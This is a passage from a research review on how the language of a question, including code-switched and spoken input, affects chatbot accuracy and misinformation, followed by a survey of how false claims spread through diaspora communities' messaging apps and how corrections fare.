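Mixing languages also lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite 1,000 hard factual questions from English into code-switched (mixed-language) text.

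| Language of the question | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.1 | 28.3 | 19.5 |
| Spanish and English | 37.9 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Hindi and English, Hindi script | 37.4 | 23.4 | 17.8 |
| Hindi and English, Latin letters | 37.4 | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| Chinese and English | 36.2 | 24.7 | 16.9 |
| Korean and English | 36.1 | 22.6 | 17.9 |

Mixing languages lowered the score by about 11% of its English value, averaged over all models and languages. GPT-4.1 scored only 2.2 points lower in Spanglish, and with 1,000 questions, part of that difference could be chance. Writing the Indian languages in Latin letters made no consistent difference, which is more encouraging than Llama 3.1 8B's near-chance score on what were probably Arabic passages in Latin letters.

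The study didn't test questions written entirely in Spanish or Korean, so it can't show whether mixing languages does harm beyond that of not using English. Its results do suggest that bilingual users would get slightly better answers to factual questions by writing them entirely in English. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) found a similar loss when it replaced nouns in English test questions with foreign ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 70% to 66% with Arabic nouns and to 67% with Chinese ones.

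Chatbots that search the web can also fail at the search step when a question mixes languages. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) tested search models on English mixed with nine languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Korean, and found that results worsened broadly. In the most extreme example, a mainly English model's score for ranking documents fell from 60 to 26 when the queries mixed in Japanese. A chatbot could therefore understand a Spanglish question about mail ballots and still answer from the wrong page.

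None of these tests includes Taglish, the mixture of Tagalog and English, so they give no accuracy figures for a Filipino American nurse who types in the Taglish she speaks at home. The omission is notable because the benchmark paper *Batayan* (2025) cites the argument that Taglish, not standard Filipino, is the everyday common language of the Philippines.

### Speaking instead of typing

Voice input should suit heritage speakers who talk easily but struggle to spell, but speech that mixes languages seems to be much harder for models than text that does. *CS3-Bench* (2025) tested seven speech models on spoken knowledge questions, both in a single language and in Mandarin mixed with English. Six models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the mixed questions, losing nearly half of the answers they had got right in a single language, and the seventh scored 12 points lower. About half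 of the models misunderstood more than a fifth of open-ended requests.

These speech models date from 2025 or earlier, so the losses may be smaller now. But the measured losses are much larger than the two to six points typical of text that mixes languages, so a user whose spoken question gets a strange answer may get a better one by typing it, even with bad spelling. Accented English and the hesitant Spanish or Vietnamese of someone raised in the United States need separate tests, because a model could mishear those speakers even when they keep to one language.

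## Why do answers change with the language?

The language of a question can change the answer in at least four ways. A model may fail to recall in Vietnamese a fact it learned in English. Its web search may return worse pages. It may use one word for two legal terms that are distinct in English, or give the rules of another country where people speak the user's language. Controlled experiments show that models often fail to recall in one language facts they learned in another, and researchers have measured how often models default to particular countries. The evidence on search is weaker, and the evidence on merged legal terms consists only of examples.

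The studies vary the language of the question, the training text or the sources. None of them recruited heritage speakers.

### Facts that stay in one language

If knowledge doesn't cross between languages, a model should do badly in Spanish on facts that people have written about only in English. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, including English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Hindi. The paper's example of such a fact is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which German websites mention often and others hardly ever. A language model wrote a question from each article, and human annotators checked the 384 questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. The models being tested had to answer from memory.

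The transfer score is the share of facts that a model gets right in another language, out of those it gets right in the original one. GPT-4o scored 67%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%. Four small open models scored between 17% and 40%. When the language changed, even the best of these models missed about a third of the facts it had gotten right in the original.

Newer models have not clearly improved at recalling facts across languages. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They estimated how often a model would correctly answer a question in a second language if it always did so in the original one. The median was 90% for older models and 97% for newer ones on math problems, and it rose from 75% to 93% on a translated reasoning exam. There was no such trend on Goldman and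 colleagues' facts, which fits the earlier contrast between nearly perfect exam scores and much weaker recall.

Models also transferred facts more easily between languages that share a script, averaging 79% compared with 62% for languages that don't. Script made little difference on the other two tests. Spanish, Vietnamese, Tagalog and Somali use the Latin alphabet, so models may transfer facts from English to them more easily than to Chinese, Korean or Arabic. This is a guess for Vietnamese, Tagalog, Somali and Arabic, which the test doesn't include.

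A missing Wikipedia article doesn't prove that the fact was absent from a model's training data in that language. Three other teams avoided this problem by controlling what their models learned.

In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) used English to teach models the birth years, death years and home cities of 400 invented people. For half of these people, the models also learned the facts in a second language, so that they would know how such questions look in that language. The researchers then asked about the other half in the second language. Llama 3 8B answered 47% of the questions correctly in French, 46% in Italian, 28% in Polish, 27% in Chinese and 15% in Japanese. No model reached 50% in any second language, although all of them had learned the facts in English.

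In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) used real facts too recent for the models to know, such as the score of a baseball game. They trained six small models on documents in one of five languages, including Spanish, and tested them in the other four. Average transfer scores ranged from 57% to 75%. These scores are much higher than the results for fictional people, but guessing may have raised them because each question had four answer options. If a model guesses at random whenever a fact fails to transfer, the true range is about 42% to 66%.

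The strictest test of whether facts transfer between languages used Persian, the language of the Iranian diaspora. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian web text. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts, so any of these facts that the model then knew in Persian must have come from English. Most of the facts did not transfer. Facts about Iranian people and places hardly transferred at all, because English text seldom mentions them. The researchers concluded that a fact must be common in English to transfer, but that being common is not enough.

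This is a problem for questions about county election rules, which are rare even in English text. But the Persian experiment used a model with only 572 million parameters, and the models in the two experiments with new facts were also small, so commercial chatbots very likely do better.

### Missing facts or unsteady answers?

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that when a large model answers incorrectly in another language, it usually still has the fact but retrieves it less consistently. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organization, was founded. In Hindi, it gave the right year, 1992. In other languages, its answers varied widely but centered on 1992, which would be unlikely if the model had no access to the fact.

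Combining a model's repeated answers to the same question can test the two explanations. Combining ten Hebrew answers will bring them closer to the Hindi one if they are only noisy, but not if the fact is missing in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues tried this with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Goldman and colleagues' questions. For about 90% of the questions, the combined answers in the two languages became about as similar as two correct answers are. Methods based on this idea raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

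The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high, since it depends on a program's numerical measure of similarity in meaning. But the result fits the earlier finding that a model's last layers are calibrated mainly for English. It may also explain why the small models did so badly on newly taught facts, if larger models store facts in a form they can retrieve in more languages.

Which explanation is right matters more to developers than to users. Someone who asks once gets one of the scattered answers, and it is wrong just as often either way. A developer can reduce noise without retraining the model, but this requires generating several answers to each question.

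*XLGoBench* (2026) found gaps between languages even on algorithmic tasks, which don't depend on recalling facts, and translation errors didn't account for them. The gaps appeared only on tasks of medium difficulty, while models scored nearly 100% on easy ones in every language.

### What a search brings back

A chatbot with web search can look up the rule. It typically turns the question into a search query, often in the user's language, and bases its answer on the pages that come back. If the reliable pages are only in English, a Vietnamese query can run into a data void and bring up an old page, a forum post or nothing useful. The void may be accidental, because nobody has translated the county's page. It can also attract people with an agenda, as de la Fuente and colleagues note, because a few planted pages face little competition.

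If search causes the language gap, the cited sources should differ between languages, and so should the answers that rely on them. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, which asks models the same questions in several languages, found the difference in sources. In September 2026 it ran ten audits with web search on, mostly about elections and politics in Europe. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the 98 matching English answers. Mistral's model gave half of those 14 answers. The count is a minimum because some of the saved lists of search results are incomplete.

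These saved search results don't prove that a model read or used the pages. In one case, though, Mistral's Russian answer about Armenia's election followed a site under EU sanctions. The zero for English also depends on the topics. ISD's *Talking Points* (2025) asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources.

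Policy Genome found no meaningful difference between languages for any of seven models on two US election questions: whether the president can cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections, and whether noncitizens vote in large enough numbers to change federal results. Search was off for both questions, so the result is consistent with the search explanation, but both also have well-publicized answers, so the topic could explain it equally well. The models could also have been wrong in the same way in every language.

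Other answers changed with the language even without search. Qwen3.7 Plus gave conflicting answers to a question about why Romania had annulled the first round of its presidential election in 2024. In two of three test rounds, it correctly confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. When the question was worded differently, its English answers confirmed the annulment every time. This looks more like the unsteady retrieval that Piratla and colleagues describe than like missing knowledge.

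NewsGuard's audit of Mandarin answers gives more examples of chatbots relying on poor sources. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English answers. When asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said yes and cited the Chinese state agency Xinhua. When asked in English, it found no credible evidence of one.

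| Topic of the false claim | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

Taiwan had the highest rates in both languages but the smaller gap between them. Lin and Blachez attribute this to international media reporting little local news from Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media to supply much of what chatbots find. This shortage exists in English too, so asking again in English offers little protection. The overall nine-point difference between the languages is about two standard errors if the answers were independent, and three chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English. NewsGuard also chose claims that Chinese state media promote, so the result is weak evidence about Mandarin answers to questions about American rules.

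Search is a plausible cause of the wrong answers, but none of these audits tested it by giving a model the same pages in both languages and checking whether the difference disappeared. In the voting audit, the mix of cited sources was similar in English and Spanish, so a shift toward bad websites can't explain most of the gap there.

### Fewer failures in French than in English

The ten chatbots in NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) failed less often in French than in English. An answer counted as a failure if it contained a false claim from the news or gave no real response. Sadeghi and colleagues give the rates for all seven languages.

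| Language | Failure rate | Difference from English, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 55% | +12 |
| Chinese | 51% | +8 |
| Spanish | 48% | +5 |
| German | 43% | 0 |
| English | 43% | – |
| Italian | 39% | −4 |
| French | 34% | −9 |

The unrounded percentages are consistent with 300 answers per language. If that is the sample size, the standard error of each difference is about four points, or more if several chatbots got the same claims wrong. The Spanish deficit could easily be chance. The Russian deficit is about three standard errors, and the French advantage is a little over two.

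English did not come first, though it should have if the amount of training text decided how well chatbots handle false claims. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the Russian and Chinese results to lower-quality sources and state-controlled narratives, and good French news coverage of the same claims could explain the French result. The audit didn't test either explanation. The rate also combines falsehoods with non-answers, so a language could score badly just because chatbots decline to answer more often in it.

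### Legal terms that merge in translation

In the late-registration example, the voter has to register at the county election office, not at her polling place. A Vietnamese answer that calls both "the voting office" would be a reasonable word-by-word translation, but it could send her to the polling place, where nobody can register her. The voting audit found Spanish answers that failed to distinguish these same terms.

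If merged terms were a major cause, models would make mistakes mainly where the law depends on the lost distinction, even when given the correct English page, and a glossary of official terms would remove those errors. No published experiment seems to have tested this, and no one seems to have counted how many wrong answers come from merged terms.

The closest evidence comes from a Policy Genome test that asked whether the French party National Rally is pro-Russian. Grok 4.6 began its answer with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French in all five rounds. Both sets of answers acknowledged the party's ties to Russia, but the French ones used "pro-Russian" to mean something like acting for the Kremlin. Search was off in three rounds and on in two, so it didn't cause the difference. The meaning of a legal term could shift between languages in the same way, although statutes define legal terms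 more tightly than people define political labels.

### Whose rules does the model give?

In the 2024 voting test, some answers in Spanish were about elections in Latin America and Spain, but Proof News gives examples and no rate. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem more broadly, using 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency phone number. The researchers asked 32 models these questions in 12 languages without naming a country, and compared the replies with the correct answers for 49 places.

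In languages other than English, 50% of replies included the US answer. Coincidence would account for 26%, since some countries share the American rule. The researchers treat the excess as a bias, which it is for someone in Seoul. But it helps a Korean speaker in Los Angeles, who is poorly served by the half of replies that leave out the US answer. Grok 4, the model with the largest measured bias, would often serve that speaker best.

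Many of the replies that included the US answer also gave answers for other countries. A reply in Korean to a question about the international phone code listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Such a list is harmless when the user knows which entry applies to her, but less so for a recent immigrant who doesn't know whether a rule from home also applies in the United States.

In Spanish, the models gave the answers for the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A Salvadoran in Maryland who asks about a rule back home without naming the country is therefore at a particular disadvantage. The test doesn't cover Vietnamese, Tagalog, Arabic or Somali. Its prompts also contained only the question, whereas consumer chatbots may have the user's location, which should reduce the confusion.

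Naming the country helps when a model confuses one country with another, but it doesn't always fix the answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country, some models still answered with the American rule, and this mistake made up a larger share of the remaining errors among the more accurate models. It does no harm to someone asking about American rules. A model can also avoid guessing the country by not answering yet. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave no answer to 64% of questions about cities when the prompt contained no clue to the place. Asking which country the user means would be more useful than giving no answer.

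Country confusion can explain very little of the 16-point gap in the voting audit, where nearly all the practical questions named the state.

### Asking in English and translating the answer

One remedy is to translate the question into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. *PolyFact* (2026) lists this among the existing remedies for uneven recall. There seems to be no published test of it on American voting or benefits questions, but the voting audit gives a rough upper limit on its benefit. If translation lost nothing, the share of complete Spanish answers would rise from 55% to the English rate of 71%, which would fix about a third of the incomplete ones.

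Switching to English should work best for facts that the model learned in English, including most American rules. It can make answers worse for facts rooted in the user's other language. In Goldman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 79% of facts from Hindi, so switching would lose about one in five. GPT-4o answered slightly better in Hindi in tests by Rohera and colleagues, which also suggests that switching can hurt. NewsGuard's results suggest that switching from French to English could worsen answers about false claims in the news.

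Translating a question into English can also garble it if it mixes languages or has unusual spelling, and translating the answer back can merge distinct legal terms or turn a hedge into a firm statement. The translated question may not show that the user reads only Vietnamese, so the model may send her to an English page she can't check.

Models might do some of this work unprompted. Bajpai and colleagues found that letting Gemini models reason before answering improved transfer on all three tests. The models usually reasoned 15–20% longer in languages other than English, which makes answers slower and more expensive, though they didn't visibly translate the whole question into English first.

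### Giving the model the right page

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with their questions and found that supplying the source text worked far better than hinting at where the knowledge was.

| Help added to the question | Right in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 35.3% | 64.4% |
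| The name of the original language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The title of the article in that language | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The text itself | 94.3% | 96.0% |

The last row is a best case, because the answer was in the text and the model didn't have to search for it. Results in real use can be much worse. In the voting audit, nearly half of the Spanish answers were incomplete or wrong even with search on. A model can miss the relevant page, or find it and leave out an exception.

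The language of the source text matters too. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same content and questions in several languages. All five did worse outside English, with a pooled gap of 0.078, or about eight points out of 100 if the scores run from 0 to 1. So, as with the Icelandic passages, giving a model an official leaflet in the user's language may not be enough for it to answer correctly.

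Factchequeado, the fact-checking group behind the 2024 test, built a narrower version of this remedy. According to Proof News, its Electobot answered questions in Spanish about the election over WhatsApp by searching the group's own articles. Searching a closed collection keeps out state media and outdated forum posts, but the bot can answer only what the editors have covered, and someone has to update the collection whenever a rule changes.

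A model could also read the county's English page, answer in Vietnamese and link to the county's Vietnamese page. The voter would get an answer based on the more complete source and a link she can read. But if the county has updated only the English page, the Vietnamese page will contradict the answer, and she won't be able to tell which is out of date.

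## How does false information reach diaspora communities?

False claims often reach diaspora communities through relatives and friends in private group chats, where platforms' warning labels don't appear and fact-checkers can't see what people share. Many people come across these claims without looking for news. Latinos who get news from Spanish-language social media are more likely to believe false political stories than Latinos who get it from English-language social media. This is the best evidence of a difference in belief, but surveys don't show that diaspora communities as a whole believe more falsehoods than other Americans.

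These studies are about people and their media, and almost none cover chatbots. Most participants belong to diaspora communities, but no study recruited heritage speakers as a separate group. The findings still matter for chatbots because a user may ask a question that includes a false claim from a family chat.

### One rumor, several apps

In July 2024, a message on WeChat claimed to come from a Secret Service sniper whose superiors had stopped him from killing the man who shot at Donald Trump. Piyaoba, a Chinese-language fact-checking site, traces the rumor in *Fighting Disinformation on the Chinese American Front Lines*. It first appeared in English on the anonymous forum 4chan and then on Facebook. Someone translated it into Chinese, and it circulated on X before spreading on WeChat. Reuters had already debunked it. A caller left Piyaoba a voice message asking whether the rumor was true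 and whether the site had looked into it yet.

The app at the end of such a path depends on the community.

| Channel | Where it matters | How claims spread there |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Latino and Indian communities | Groups of family and friends, in the US and abroad |
| WeChat | Chinese communities | Group chats, and accounts that publish articles |
| LINE and KakaoTalk | Taiwanese and Korean communities | Group chats |
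| Telegram | Some Latino and Vietnamese users | Private chats, and public groups that anyone can search for |
| YouTube | Latino, Vietnamese and other communities | Long videos, which people forward to their chats |
| Radio | Cuban Americans in Miami | Spanish-language broadcasts, which listeners repeat on WhatsApp |

Pew found that 46% of Latinos use WhatsApp, compared with 16% of white Americans, according to *WhatsApp, Misinformation, and Latino Political Discourse in the U.S.* (Mimizuka and Trauthig, 2022). But most people don't use messaging apps mainly for politics. *Studying mis- and disinformation in Asian diasporic communities* (Nguyễn, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 voter survey in which nearly one in six Asian Americans used messaging apps to discuss politics.

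Content also moves between these channels. *Transnational Information Networks* (Kuo, Reddi and Li, 2025) describes how a conservative news channel's video may go from YouTube into a family's WhatsApp group, or play in the background of a home that several generations share. Hmong Americans have used conference-call software for mass communication. A test of public posts on one platform would miss most of this.

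Claims cross borders in both directions. In *Taking the power back* (Ozawa, Woolley and Lukito, 2024), one community leader says that quite a few Colombian YouTube accounts talk about American politics. Another had seen channels for QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, in Venezuela, Peru and Colombia. Piyaoba describes how the false claim that Black Americans may legally shoplift goods worth less than $950 began on Chinese-language social media in the United States. Chinese state media picked it up, it spread in Taiwan, and someone eventually translated it back into English.

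A claim can also change as it passes from one language to another. The Miami Herald describes messages that pair a genuine English news article with Spanish text that misrepresents it, and people then react to the Spanish text. A bilingual reader could open the article and notice the mismatch, but a recent immigrant who reads only Spanish would see a false claim that appears to have a respectable source.

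### People meet these claims without looking for them

*I Don't Even Watch News (Voluntarily) on WeChat* (2026), by Mimizuka, Glover and colleagues, draws on 61 interviews with Chinese, Indian and Mexican Americans in Texas. Participants didn't go to messaging apps for news, but they saw a lot of political news there, including false stories. This frustrated them, but they felt unable to leave because their families and communities organize their lives on these apps. The researchers call this exposure "socially-compelled."

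Mimizuka and Trauthig heard much the same from Cuban and Venezuelan Americans in Miami and Mexican Americans in San Antonio. Few participants called WhatsApp an important news source, but when discussing their daily habits, most agreed that they came across the most news on messaging apps. Researchers who asked only "Where do you get your news?" in a survey would therefore underestimate this exposure.

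One participant, a 37-year-old Mexican immigrant called Ray in the essay, had a group chat with about 15 childhood friends. One friend began flooding it with memes and videos in Spanish and English, including claims that COVID-19 wasn't a real threat. Ray said more than half the group eventually decided against vaccination. This is only his explanation of his friends' choices, and some of them may have been reluctant already. But the example shows why the source matters, because the claims came from someone they had all grown up with.

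Most other participants said they ignored dubious messages or avoided clicking on forwarded links. They disagreed about who was most at risk. Some parents worried about their college-age children, while the children were convinced that their parents and grandparents believed more false information and forwarded it faster.

Interviews like these are useful for learning how people come across a claim and why they trust it, but not for measuring how common either experience is. Mimizuka and Trauthig chose people who regularly use messaging apps to talk with their diaspora community, so a Vietnamese American who rarely uses these apps could have a very different experience.

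### Are private chats a testing ground?

Ozawa and colleagues gathered a large collection of messages and, between September 2020 and September 2021, interviewed 12 leaders of organizations that serve Chinese, Arab, Colombian, Argentinian and Indian communities. All 12 said YouTube was central, because much of the false content is video. Several believed that political actors test versions of a false story in private chats, where few outsiders will notice, and then post the successful ones publicly.

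To check the leaders' impressions, the team collected 450,300 messages posted in 24 public Telegram groups between July 2020 and December 2021. They counted the messages per month and used a program to group words that often appeared together into topics. The topics included COVID-19 vaccines, Joe Biden and election fraud. Many messages linked to YouTube or other platforms.

This supports the leaders' account of which subjects came up and how the platforms connect. It doesn't show how much false information Latinos see, because the researchers picked the groups for having spread it. Ozawa and colleagues write that misinformation peaked after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, but their monthly count includes all messages, true and false.

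The idea that private chats serve as a testing ground is also still a perception. Confirming it would require tracing individual claims to show that they appeared in private chats first, which the researchers recommend as a next step. The sniper rumor spread in the opposite direction, from public sites to WeChat.

### Why corrections stay behind

In 2020, warning labels on Twitter and Facebook posts did not carry over when someone shared the posts on other platforms, according to First Draft's *It’s crucial to understand how misinformation flows through diaspora communities*. Even if they had carried over, a screenshot or new translation would not have included them.

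WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption lets only the people in a chat read its messages, so the company can't compare a forwarded claim with published fact-checks. WeChat blocks messages that contain certain keywords, because the Chinese government regulates it heavily. But this censorship doesn't target falsehood, and it may have held back useful health information early in the pandemic.

Fact-checkers can join some groups, but there are few fact-checkers. One Chinese-language team on WeChat had 21 people, which First Draft contrasts with the app's 1.2 billion users. That comparison exaggerates the shortage because most of those users live in China, but 21 people is still very few for the Chinese diaspora.

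People in a chat could correct each other but often don't want to. Close ties discouraged the Texas participants from challenging false claims, and some stopped talking about politics. A Taiwanese interviewee told Nguyễn and colleagues that political LINE groups end in fights and then "Everyone leaves." In San Antonio, a 20-year-old student said, "I am not going to argue with my grandma." US-raised speakers who could check a claim in English may also feel the least able to contradict an older relative.

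Corrections seem to work when people read them. *Latino-Targeted Misinformation and the Power of Factual Corrections* (2022) reports an experiment in which false claims made people's beliefs less accurate and fact-checks eliminated the effect. Neither trusting the media nor using it protected people from the false claims. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reached a similar conclusion after seven randomized trials among Latinos, in which debunking a claim improved people's accuracy. Warning people in advance, or prebunking, increased their confidence that they could spot false information, but not necessarily their ability to do so.

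However, researchers in an experiment show participants the correction, while in a family chat someone has to find it, translate it if necessary and be willing to post it.

### Claims that a translated test would miss

Nguyễn and colleagues argue that misinformation research focuses too much on English and on American platforms such as Facebook and Twitter. Their article is a commentary on early research into Vietnamese, Taiwanese, Chinese and Indian communities, so it describes cases but does not estimate how common they are.

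In these cases, false claims draw on a community's own history. In a Vietnamese Telegram message from 2021, a subscriber of a conservative influencer claimed that communists had set up Black Lives Matter to loot and cheat people. For someone whose family fled a communist government, the word "communist" may recall a personal loss that a typical American reader doesn't share. Some focus group participants said their relatives dismissed Vietnamese-language fact-checks as "socialist", so translating the fact-checks wasn't enough to make these relatives trust them.

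Piyaoba reports that many of the claims it deals with originated in Chinese. Some compare racial justice protests or American schools to the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that began in China in 1966. A plain fact-check is of limited use against these claims because readers may need to know some of both countries' history to see what is wrong with the comparison.

The chatbots in the voting audit refuted well-known American rumors almost equally often in English and Spanish, but a test translated from English is unlikely to include rumors that circulate only in another language. A model could answer many questions about Black Lives Matter correctly and still not recognize a rumor about it that a Vietnamese-speaking user has heard. It could also give her a correct answer that sounds like it comes from the side she already distrusts.

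Political differences within a diaspora also affect which claims people see. Two people can write equally good Chinese and hold opposite views on Taiwan's independence, and a model can't infer from the language of their prompts which claims each has seen.

### Do diaspora users believe more falsehoods?

In September 2024 DDIA asked Latino adults whether they had seen certain false claims and whether they believed them. One claim was that Democrats were leaving the border insecure so that undocumented immigrants could vote for them. Of the people who had seen this claim, 40% believed it. In the whole sample, 20% had both seen and believed it, which implies that about half had seen it. Reporting only the 40% would double the apparent level of belief.

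Across the poll's claims, 66% of participants rejected the claim or were unsure. DDIA concludes that Latinos are not inherently more susceptible to misinformation than the general population. That may well be right, but the poll can't show it because it sampled only Latinos. Only 10% of participants answered in Spanish, so the poll also provides little evidence about people who depend on that language.

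Bui, Moy and Liu (2026), in *Converging Exposures, Divergent Experiences*, surveyed 2,000 people in fall 2024 for the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC. About 1,750 were Asian American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and the survey included a general population group for comparison. Participants could answer in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Korean, Tagalog or Vietnamese. Asian Americans reported seeing false news about as often as the general population group, and were about equally likely to have shared it.

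The comparison group had only about 250 people, so the study could easily have missed a five-point difference in sharing. But the result counts against the idea that Asian Americans in general are much more misinformed.

English proficiency made more of a difference.

| | Limited English | Advanced English | Native English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow news only in other languages | 28% | 4% | 2% |
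| Have shared a political story they later found was false | 42% | 33% | 31% |
| Have shared a political story they knew was false | 28% | about 20% | about 20% |

In one survey, people with limited English reported seeing partly inaccurate news less often than native speakers did. They averaged 1.94 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often), while native speakers averaged 2.49. But they were more likely to have shared a false story. A likely explanation is that people can only report the inaccurate news they notice. Someone who recognizes fewer false stories will report seeing fewer and may share more of them. Native speakers were also more confident that they could recognize made-up news, although the survey didn't test whether they could.

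The 11-point difference in accidental sharing would be about three standard errors if the survey were a random sample of roughly 280 people with limited English and 800 native speakers, but the survey company recruited set numbers from each ethnic group. English ability also doesn't explain all the differences between groups. Filipino and Indian participants, whose communities tend to speak English well, reported more accidental sharing (39% and 38%) than Chinese and Korean participants (29% and 30%). The share varied little across immigrant generations, from 31% to 34%, so people born in the United States were not clearly less likely to report accidental sharing.

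Only 2% of the survey's participants were 45 or older, so it also leaves out most of the people whom families worry about. In DDIA's poll, older people were more likely to accept enough false claims for DDIA to class them as believers of misinformation. The share was 25% among men under 30 and 45% among men 65 or older, compared with 28% and 39% among women in the same age groups. In *Beyond Language Translation* (2025), Advancing Justice – AAJC concluded from earlier focus groups with 101 people aged 15 to 91 that campaigns aimed at elderly, low-income and non-English-speaking Asian Americans were especially effective.

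### The case for a Spanish-language difference

The strongest evidence linking language to belief in false stories comes from *How reliance on Spanish-language social media predicts beliefs in false political narratives* (Abrajano, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,116 Latinos around the 2022 midterm elections. Respondents were asked whether seven false stories were true, including one that border agents were giving Social Security numbers to people who crossed without authorization. Latinos who used Spanish-language social media for news at least three days a week were 11 percentage points more likely to believe a false story than those who used English-language social media. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 20 points, so the difference could be small or substantial.

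Because some people tend to answer "true" to any survey question, the researchers also asked about five true stories. Spanish-language users were significantly more likely to believe one of these stories, about hurricane aid to Cuba, but not the other four, so a habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain the result.

The difference remained after the researchers controlled for education, income, birthplace, party and the language people spoke at home. This suggests that the news source matters more than speaking Spanish. The finding does not describe Spanish speakers who read reliable news in Spanish.

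Abrajano and colleagues write that misinformation on social media "leads to" false beliefs, which goes further than their data allow. They compared people at the time of the survey and didn't assign anyone to a news source, so people who already believed false stories may have preferred the accounts that repeated them. The researchers also recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which leaves out anyone who uses neither.

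CSMaP's *Latinos Who Use Spanish-Language Social Media Get More Misinformation*, a related survey by the same New York University center, had similar results. Of those who relied on Spanish-language social media for news, 40% wrongly believed that Trump had received more votes than Biden in 2020, compared with 31% of those who relied on English.

Equis' *On Latinos, Misinformation and Uncertainty* (2022) reports a survey of 2,400 Latino adults. The people who had seen and believed the most false stories were politically engaged and the most likely to have a college degree and a high income. Less engaged people tended to be unsure. The survey also found that 21% of the sample had seen many false stories and remained uncertain about them. This group was younger, less often college-educated and more likely to speak mainly Spanish.

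The two surveys can both be right because they made different comparisons. Abrajano and colleagues compared people who follow political news on social media several days a week, and are therefore fairly engaged, by the language of their news. Equis compared Latinos more broadly by their interest in politics. Neither result supports the stereotype that immigrants are uninformed and believe whatever they see on their phones.

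### In-language newsrooms and fact-checkers

People can check a claim in their own language only if someone has published a reliable account in that language. In 2023 Factchequeado said that few outlets fact-checked in Spanish or served Latino communities, relative to the size of the Latino population.

Piyaoba reported in 2025 that local Chinese-language newspapers and television stations were struggling to adapt and that major platforms had cut back their own fact-checking. Co•Insights, a project that used AI to find false narratives in Asian American communities, had National Science Foundation funding only until 2024. Piyaoba belongs to a group of WeChat accounts with a combined 45,000 subscribers, while more than three million Chinese Americans use the app. The accounts therefore reach at most 1.5% of these users directly, and fewer if some subscribers follow several accounts or live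 outside the United States. Piyaoba published its 2025 report under the site's name rather than the writer's because its writers have faced severe online attacks.

In July 2026 Bui and colleagues reported that Asian Americans wanted more culturally relevant news. Over three-quarters of their participants with limited English got headlines from Asian news sources. They recommended funding for outlets that serve Asian Americans.

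Some newsrooms operate on the private apps where false information spreads. Maritza Félix started Conecta Arizona on WhatsApp in 2020, after her mother kept sending her unreliable information about COVID-19. It now reaches nearly 100,000 people a day and may get 40 to 60 fact-check requests on a busy day, according to NBCU Academy. Factchequeado ran a WhatsApp tip line during the 2024 election, News21 reported. A chatbot like Factchequeado's Electobot can also respond at any hour and without embarrassing anyone in the family group chat.

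### What carries over to chatbots

The requests to Piyaoba and Conecta Arizona show that people want help with specific messages they have received. People probably ask chatbots similar questions, which often assume the false claim is true. DDIA found that the share of Latinos who used ChatGPT daily rose from 15% to 20% during 2024, and that 66% of AI users trusted its accuracy at least somewhat. AI use has grown a great deal since then. The quality of chatbots' answers may matter most for the uncertain group in Equis' survey.

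NewsGuard's Mandarin audit also provides direct evidence that chatbots repeat some false claims from diaspora media, specifically ones that Chinese state media promote. A chatbot's web search can't read a family's WhatsApp group, so it can return a rumor from the group only if the rumor also appears on an open website, a public channel or another source the model can reach. Because there are fewer fact-checks in the community's language, the search could then find fewer reliable sources about the rumor.

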